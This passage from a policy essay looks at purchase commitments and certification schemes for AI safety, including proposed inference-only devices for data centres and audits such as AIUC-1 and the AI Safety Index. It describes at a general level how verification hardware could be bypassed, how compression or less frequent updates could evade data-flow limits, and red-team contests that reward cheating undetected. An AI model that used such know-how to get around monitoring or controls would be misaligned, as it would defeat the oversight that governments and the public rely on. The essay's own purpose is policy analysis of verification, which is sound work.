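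Donald Light, a health policy researcher, gave the harshest estimate, a cost of $4,722 per child saved, and argued that extending older vaccines would save more lives for the money. Kudymowa and colleagues could not find out how he calculated it. Dividing the $1.5 billion fund by 700,000 lives gives about $2,100 per life, but that leaves out the ordinary payments for doses and assumes that the commitment saved all of those lives. Neither figure is reliable. Snyder accepted that polio vaccination is far cheaper on average, but argued that the pneumococcal scheme could still be a good use of additional money.

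### Money promised and goods delivered

Frontier, a group of buyers led by the payments company Stripe, applied the idea to removing carbon dioxide from the air. It began in 2022 with $925 million and had reached $1.8 billion by August 2026, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Pinsent reports that all previous spending on carbon removal totaled $30 million, so Frontier has greatly increased what a supplier can hope to earn.

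Neither total measures how much carbon anyone has removed. Buyers can promise more money every year while suppliers fall behind on their contracts. Showing that the scheme worked would take verified tonnes of removed carbon and a falling cost per tonne. The scheme is also an impure test of pull funding, since Snyder described it to Kudymowa and colleagues as a mixture of push and pull.

The US government's vaccine orders of 2020 show more clearly that a buyer can receive less than it orders. In July it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, on delivery and only if regulators authorised it. Moderna received almost $1 billion towards development, as well as an order worth about $1.5 billion. Both companies delivered. AstraZeneca had an agreement worth up to $1.2 billion for 300 million doses, but US regulators never authorised its vaccine.

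Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, call these arrangements "AMC-like". The government made deals with particular companies instead of offering the same terms to any firm that met a standard. Any company with a working vaccine could have found eager buyers in 2020, so the orders probably did more to get firms to build factories early than to get them to develop a vaccine.

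The Center for Global Development says that only a handful of such commitments have followed the pneumococcal scheme, because they are expensive, slow to design and hard to administer. It lists proposals worth $10 billion to $12 billion that are ready for funders or already raising money, for products ranging from antiviral drugs to water sensors. None is for AI, although the think tank is writing for people who have become rich from AI.

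### Devices that would prevent training

The clearest proposal for AI came in July 2026, when Delaney proposed a promise to buy devices that convert existing data centres to inference only. Such data centres could run finished models for users but could not train models by adjusting their weights. The same month, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. The plan depends on checking that data centres are running models and not training more powerful ones.

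One type of device would limit the flow of data between groups of chips. When thousands of chips train a model together, they must keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion one-byte weights, a full update is a terabyte. A link limited to 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours to send it, but could still carry a great deal of text. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which limits of this kind distinguished training from inference.

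Another approach is a network tap, which copies traffic so that an inspector can check it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that optical taps inside a data centre would add 0.2 to 1.5 percent to its cost. This range is awkward for a sponsor because a fund that could equip 75 data centres at the low estimate could equip only ten at the high one.

A standard would have to cover at least these points:

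| Requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Training becomes far slower | Experts try to train a model by any method they like, and the tester measures the slowdown |
| Inference stays cheap | The tester runs ordinary work with and without the device |
| Nobody can bypass the device secretly | Attackers get the hardware for several months and try to open, fool or replace it |
| The device leaks no secrets | The data centre's own specialists look for ways to extract weights or users' messages |
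| The device fits existing buildings | Installers retrofit several types of data centre |

The first test is the hardest to write. If it simply limits data flow, developers may get around it by exchanging training updates less often or compressing them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets three possible thresholds for substantially slowing training with today's methods. An inspector could account for more than 95 percent of a data centre's computation, wipe its memory every few minutes, or recompute its outputs so thoroughly that hidden messages have less than 0.01 percent of the capacity. The paper reports no known prototype that met any of these thresholds.

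Estimates of how long the work would take are short but uncertain. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking compliance with rules on data centres looks possible within a few years, given serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that developing chips that can run models but not train them would take one to four years, and warns that people could adapt some existing inference chips for training fairly easily.

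The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reported in 2026 that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on this technology. It recommends grants, prizes, shared test equipment and a pilot data centre. Its most relevant idea is a contest in which teams would receive small computing clusters, sign mock agreements about how to use them, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching another team. That would be a good way to test a device before buying thousands of them, but a single rack of advanced chips can cost more than $3 million, so even a scheme that pays only for finished devices would need push funding for the tests.

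### Other proposals, and the nearest real purchase

A few people have suggested other purchases for AI safety. In a 2024 reply to Pinsent's post, a reader mentioned a group that was considering a commitment to buy "AI safety credits", but didn't say what a credit would represent. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a US defence contract for Nvidia to design verification hardware, which the government could compel the company to prioritise. This would bring in the leading chip designer, but naming the supplier in advance gives up the main advantage of an open offer. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would reward chipmakers for building in security features by giving them easier access to foreign markets. That access might be worth more to them than a subsidy, and the government would not have to spend money on purchases.

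*Additional research for Plan A* says the AI Futures Project is itself considering a different reward, sizeable cash prizes for follow-up research.

The British government has come closest to a real purchase. Its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published in June, increases a £100 million commitment to buy new inference chips to £150 million. The commitment is meant to give hardware firms, especially British ones, a customer. The chips are for a public supercomputer, and the plan requires high performance but no barrier to using them for training. It shows that a government will promise to buy AI hardware, though this commitment isn't aimed at safety.

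### Who would use the devices?

Health ministries wanted pneumococcal vaccine but couldn't afford it, so lowering the price was enough to increase its use. An AI company may not want an inference-only device even if it is free. Suppose a data centre is worth $1 billion and the device costs 1 percent of that, or $10 million. If losing the option to train models makes the data centre worth 5 percent less to its owner, the owner loses $50 million by installing the device, even if a sponsor covers its full price. Paying developers on delivery would therefore produce devices that go unused. To get them used, the sponsor would have to pay for each month that a device operates in a working data centre, or a government would have to require its use.

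Governments would be the natural customers for verification devices if they agreed to limit training, since each would want proof that the others were complying. But they have no such agreement, and they may hesitate to sign one while they cannot verify it. A philanthropist could break the deadlock by paying for devices that might never be needed, as insurance. The value of that insurance depends on how long the devices would otherwise take to produce once politicians wanted them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments need not wait for hardware, because human inspectors inside AI companies could monitor a slowdown. If so, the devices would mainly make inspection less intrusive, though that might matter a great deal to companies and governments with secrets to protect.

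Some customers may want related products for their own reasons. Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that developers want to prove claims about their models without exposing secrets, and that their customers want to know which model they are really using. Chips with some of these functions already exist, as *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends that governments use specially protected data centres for national security work, and says builders could start with proven technology. Tight limits on outgoing data would make models harder to steal and, as a side effect, harder to train across several sites.

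A first commitment could therefore be to buy security technology, which already has buyers. But a company can usually switch off a device it bought to protect its own secrets, while a device that enforces an agreement has to keep working even if its owner tries to disable it. A sponsor should pay for that extra protection, since companies will presumably buy ordinary security without help.

### A standard that can change

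The vaccine's donors made their pledge in 2007, and the first supply contracts followed in 2010. AI hardware and training methods can change a lot in three years. Developers already use models to generate much of the data that trains later models, so a data centre that ran only inference could still contribute to training elsewhere. A standard written around a particular chip or limit on data flow could be obsolete before the first delivery.

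If the sponsor reserved the right to tighten the standard, the hold-up problem would return, because a firm could spend $40 million to meet one version and the sponsor could then announce another. Firms near completion would also lobby for a version that suited their own design and excluded rivals, a danger Kremer and colleagues identify for any product close to market.

A better arrangement would specify the result, such as slowing skilled attackers by a certain amount, and leave the method open. The sponsor could place several small orders in sequence and revise the test only between orders. Firms would then know what the current order required, though they would invest less than they would for one large order.

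Payment per unit also suits some safety technologies better than others. Snyder notes that an Ebola vaccine good enough to end an outbreak quickly would sell few doses, so a commitment tied to sales would reward it less than a less effective vaccine. Similarly, if the best answer to the training problem is a program that anyone could copy, its inventor might have nothing to sell by the unit, and a lump-sum prize would work better.

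## Do certificates, ratings and awards make companies safer?

Certificates, ratings and awards reward a company mainly by improving its reputation. Crash-test ratings have made cars much safer, but other schemes have attracted firms that were worse than average. The AI certificates and ratings of 2026 resemble those other schemes in some respects.

### When a certificate is a useful signal

Customers often can't tell a careful firm from a careless one. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed that a signal can solve this kind of problem if it is hard to acquire, but less hard for those who have the quality it signals.

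Suppose a certificate brings its holder $5 million in extra business. A careful firm already does most of what the auditors look for and can pass by spending $2 million, while a careless firm would have to spend $8 million. The careful firm gains $3 million by applying and the careless one would lose $3 million, so only careful firms apply and customers are right to trust the certificate. This works only if the extra business is worth between $2 million and $8 million.

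Now suppose the auditors become lax and accept a written policy as proof that a safeguard works. The careless firm can produce the paperwork for $3 million, so it gains $2 million by applying. Customers will eventually notice. If they would pay $5 million to be certain that a firm is careful, careless firms will keep applying until they make up 40 percent of certificate holders. The certificate is then worth only the $3 million that a careless firm spends to get it, and a careful firm's gain has fallen from $3 million to $1 million.

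The problem can get worse if careless firms have more to gain from a certificate. A company that customers already trust might earn only $1 million from it and not bother to apply, while an unknown company with something to hide might earn much more. Certified firms are then less trustworthy than the rest. The same kind of adverse selection left the Royal Society of Arts with mostly minor inventions.

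A certificate can also identify careful firms without making any firm safer. In the first example, the careful firm was already careful and the careless firm doesn't change, so harm falls only if customers switch. But if the benefit rose to $9 million and the audit stayed strict, it would be worthwhile for the careless firm to spend $8 million on real safeguards. Every firm would then be certified and safe. Every firm can also end up certified when the audit is very lax, so a scheme's popularity isn't evidence of whether the firms are safe.

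### Crash tests

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. In 2012 it introduced a test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. Only three of the first eleven cars earned one of the top two ratings. By 2016, according to the Institute, thirteen manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned the top rating. No US regulation covered this type of crash, so the rating was very probably the reason for the changes.

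Some manufacturers did little more than they needed to earn a top rating. In 2016 the Institute crashed seven top-rated small SUVs on the passenger's side instead of the driver's, and only one did well enough for a top rating. The Institute then began rating passenger protection and required a decent result for its highest 2018 award. Ten of the first thirteen midsize cars in the new test earned the top rating. They were a different type of vehicle from the SUVs, but the improvement fits the earlier pattern.

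There is also evidence that drivers of better-rated cars are less likely to die in real crashes. *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (Teoh and Lund, 2011), a study by researchers at the Institute, compared driver deaths in cars with different ratings. When another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars with the top side-impact rating were 70 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars with the lowest, after adjusting for differences between drivers and vehicles. Cautious people may prefer highly rated cars, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

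People who promote AI insurance like to cite insurers' crash tests, and sometimes overstate their effect. VentureBeat credits the tests with encouraging airbags and seat belts years before governments required them. The dates don't support this for seat belts, which US rules required in new cars from 1968, long before the Institute began publishing its crash ratings in 1995.

### Chemical plants and privacy seals

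In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association later made its members adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and emergency planning. Members assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel those that fell behind.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They used data on about 3,600 plants that had to report their toxic emissions by law. The firms that joined had been dirtier than others in their line of business, and they improved more slowly than non-members once the programme was running.

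Later research is more mixed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent, but in a companion study they found that it reduced accidents by about 69 percent. Members may have followed the codes where they stood to gain, since an accident damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours.

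Privacy seals are a clearer case of adverse selection. Websites paid TRUSTe, the best-known company issuing these seals, to display one for their privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the TRUSTe seal, using data from a service that automatically checked which websites sent spam or spread spyware. About 5.4 percent of the sites with a seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of those without one.

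Commercial sites that collect a lot of data are riskier and more likely to want a seal, but when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, those with and without a seal still differed significantly in risk. Sites with a stricter competitor's seal were slightly less risky than sites with no seal. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it promised, and TRUSTe agreed to settle.

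### What the auditors measure and who pays them

The Institute measures what happens to a dummy in a crash, which is close to the harm that drivers want to avoid. A careless firm can produce a privacy policy or a self-assessment much more easily than a car that protects its driver. Insurers, who pay when drivers are hurt, fund the Institute, and it usually buys the cars it tests from dealers. TRUSTe, by contrast, would have lost a customer each time it refused a seal.

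These schemes differ in too many ways to show how much each difference matters, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat isolates the effect of auditors' incentives fairly well. Certain factories there had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy.

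Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 percent. The new system made auditors 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment shows that honest audits can change what firms do as well as what they report, though it doesn't show which part of the new system had the largest effect.

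### What the AI schemes examine

Three schemes for AI illustrate the range:

| Scheme | What it examines | Does anyone test the AI system? | Who pays for the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's procedures for managing AI | Not as part of the audit | The organisation |
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent and the company's controls around it | Yes, every quarter | The company that sells the agent |
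| AI Safety Index | A developer's publications, survey answers and public record | Only through other organisations' tests | A non-profit, with volunteer reviewers |

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, requires an organisation to write an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned certification under the standard, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have earned it for some of their AI services.

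A certificate lasts three years, with a check each year. ISO/IEC (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems. This outside supervision makes it less likely that an audit is purely for show, though the company being certified still pays the auditor.

The audit shows that a company has a process for deciding how to handle risks, which is useful to a customer who worries that nobody is responsible for them, but it doesn't show that the decisions are good. The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a company could drop a promise to pause development and keep its certificate if it followed its own procedures. The certificate is also a poor signal in Spence's sense. A large company with a big compliance department can probably pass the audit more cheaply than a small, careful laboratory, so the cost depends at least as much on bureaucracy as on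 safety.

### AIUC-1 and its link to insurance

AIUC-1 is closer to a crash test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 for AI agents. The standard has 51 requirements, as Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, explains for ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate. The process usually takes four to eight weeks:

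1. AIUC reviews the agent's tasks, safeguards and documentation, and lists the gaps.
2. The company fixes them.
3. AIUC attacks the working agent with thousands of simulated scenarios, looking for faults such as prompt injection, leaked data and false statements.
4. An outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent passes.

AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns each year. Schellman, the first firm AIUC authorised to do these audits, also certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001.

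The tests suit ordinary business risks better than catastrophic ones. One of the standard's six parts covers misuse for cyberattacks and catastrophic harm, but cybersecurity executive Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that a company can meet requirements in that part with documents alone. He also points out that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the company chooses which agent to certify and which of its tools and data to include. A customer who sees the badge may be using a different product from the same company.

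ElevenLabs announced that its agents had undergone 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk, but not how many they had failed. The number of tests alone doesn't show how safe the agents are. If an agent resists 99 percent of 5,835 attacks, about 58 succeed, and whether that is acceptable depends on what those attacks could do. Limebear says that companies receive a full breakdown of the results, so it makes sense for customers to ask for it.

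The main reward for certification is insurance. ElevenLabs used its certificate to obtain a policy that covers its voice agents, for example when one gives a customer wrong information. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance offers a third way to align companies' incentives, besides government rules and voluntary promises.

The argument works if the insurer can tell careful agents from careless ones. Suppose a careless agent causes an average of $300,000 a year in insured losses and a careful one causes $100,000. An insurer that can tell which is which can charge the company with the careful agent up to $200,000 a year less, which gives the other company a reason to spend up to $200,000 a year on safeguards.

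Insurance does much less to prevent disasters. If a policy pays at most $10 million and an AI agent has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected damage is $100,000 a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1,000 of it. The premium therefore gives the company almost no reason to prevent the disaster.

AIUC has several roles that could conflict. It writes the standard, authorises the auditors, runs the tests and sells insurance that depends on the certificate. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, it also helps applicants fix gaps before the tests. The company being certified chooses its auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it.

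AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would cost their own insurance business money. VentureBeat quotes Kvist as saying that insurers who understate a risk "have to pay the bill and go out of business". This is an advantage over TRUSTe, but its size depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Kvist has said that "leading insurers" are offering the coverage, so some of the losses may fall on them instead.

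In October the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs the widely used SOC 2 security reports, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Involving an established professional body could make auditors more careful. Having someone other than the client assign and pay them would help more.

Recent holders of AIUC-1 certification include the coding tool Cursor (Moras, *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*) and the accounting software company BlackLine (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Such companies often build their agents on models from developers like OpenAI and Anthropic. AIUC-1 requires them to vet their suppliers, so it might eventually put some pressure on the developers, but it doesn't certify the developers' models for other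 uses.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute grades the largest developers about twice a year. Its two-page summary describes the aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards" (Future of Life Institute, July 2026). Companies don't pay for their grades, and seven outside experts volunteer to assign them. However, the institute isn't neutral, because it campaigns on AI policy and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

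Future of Life Institute staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains for the latest edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Experts each graded some of the domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, on a scale where a C is 2.0 and an A is 4.0.

Only four of the 37 indicators are scores from standard tests of a model's behaviour, and all four are in one domain, Current Harms, which has nine indicators. If reviewers weighted those nine equally, the tests would determine about 7 percent of the overall score. Most of the rest depends on what companies have published or told the institute, though reviewers also consider lawsuits, accidents and how companies treat staff who raise concerns. The institute admits that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

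In the section on whistleblowing policies, for example, the institute scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items and gave a zero wherever it had no information. Google scored 5.6, slightly more than OpenAI's 5.4, although OpenAI had published its policy and Google had only described its own in the institute's survey. Meta scored 4.7 while it was enforcing an agreement that stops a former director from criticising the company. The index counts that conduct under a separate indicator, so a reader who saw only the policy score would think well of Meta.

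### Has any developer changed a practice?

The best-documented changes are in disclosure. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to complete its survey, one of the indicators in its index, and Meta did so for the next edition. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had earned praise in December for completing it. The index very probably caused these responses, since the survey wouldn't exist without it, but answering questions doesn't make a model safer.

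Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is a more substantial case. The company shared details of it with the institute in 2025 and promised to release a public version soon. It had done so by the index's July 2026 edition, in which its governance grade rose from B- to B. The index may have hastened the decision to publish. But a California law that took effect in January 2026 also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, which gave Anthropic another reason to get its policy ready.

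Meta also widened its bug bounty, which the index counts, to cover catastrophic risks. Nothing public shows that it did this for the grade.

ElevenLabs reports that one customer strengthened its agent while seeking AIUC-1 certification, through testing and help from ElevenLabs' engineers. The customer appears to be Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website whose agent answers enquiries around the clock. It earned the certificate in four weeks, and Limebear writes that its engineers needed less than two hours to set up the tests.

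That account comes from the seller and doesn't describe what changed. It is also hard to tell how much safer the agent became, because AIUC runs its main tests after the company has fixed the gaps. AIUC could measure the improvement by running the same attacks before and after the repairs, and it could publish both success rates. That record would be similar to the Institute's record of cars that manufacturers redesigned.

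No developer appears to have said publicly that it redesigned or delayed a frontier model to earn a certificate or a grade. Reputational pressure was evidently too weak to hold Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to their promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. All four have weakened or abandoned those promises despite the index. In *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Sabina Nong, who led evidence collection for the index, says that Anthropic once promised to pause unilaterally and now promises only to consider pausing if competitors do the same. Nong concludes that corporate self-governance is inadequate.

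### Safer systems or more publication?

The overall scores have changed little for the leading companies and a great deal for some of the others. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 scores come first in the table:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
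| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 |

Small differences in grades mean very little. OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C in 2026 reflects a drop of 0.03, and one passage of the report still calls its grade a C+. The panel also changed between the last two editions, as two reviewers left and one joined.

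Even large changes in a company's score can come from changes in the rating method. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled between July and December 2025. The December edition still assessed R1, which DeepSeek had released in January, so a safer new model can't explain the rise. For the December edition, reviewers received a new guide to Chinese regulation and gave Chinese companies credit for practices that the law required. That may well have been fairer, but it made the two scores hard to compare. The institute also replaced two tests of robustness and added three indicators for signing voluntary commitments.

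Meta's improvement in 2026 came mostly from disclosure and written plans. Its grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+ and its grade for safety frameworks from D+ to C-, while its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. The two grades for current harms are not directly comparable, because the institute had added indicators for serious incidents and military use to that domain. But the rise in Meta's overall score is not evidence that its products were doing less harm.

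Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the same edition where a reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers liked the framework's detailed definitions and provision for outside review. Those are real merits, since outsiders can't check a secret plan. But a company shouldn't be able to make up for a weaker promise by describing it in more detail.

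The institute's website lists ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort" (Future of Life Institute, July 2026). Some of them, such as restoring the promise to pause, would take much more than modest effort. Others, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, are easy for careful and careless companies alike, so they are only weak evidence that a company is careful.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly tells business customers that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs. The institute could make them more informative by publishing one score for tests and incidents and another for plans and disclosure. It could also ask each new panel to regrade a sample of the previous edition's evidence without seeing the old grades. If the same evidence earned a different grade, readers would know how much of a company's rise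 or fall came from the reviewers.
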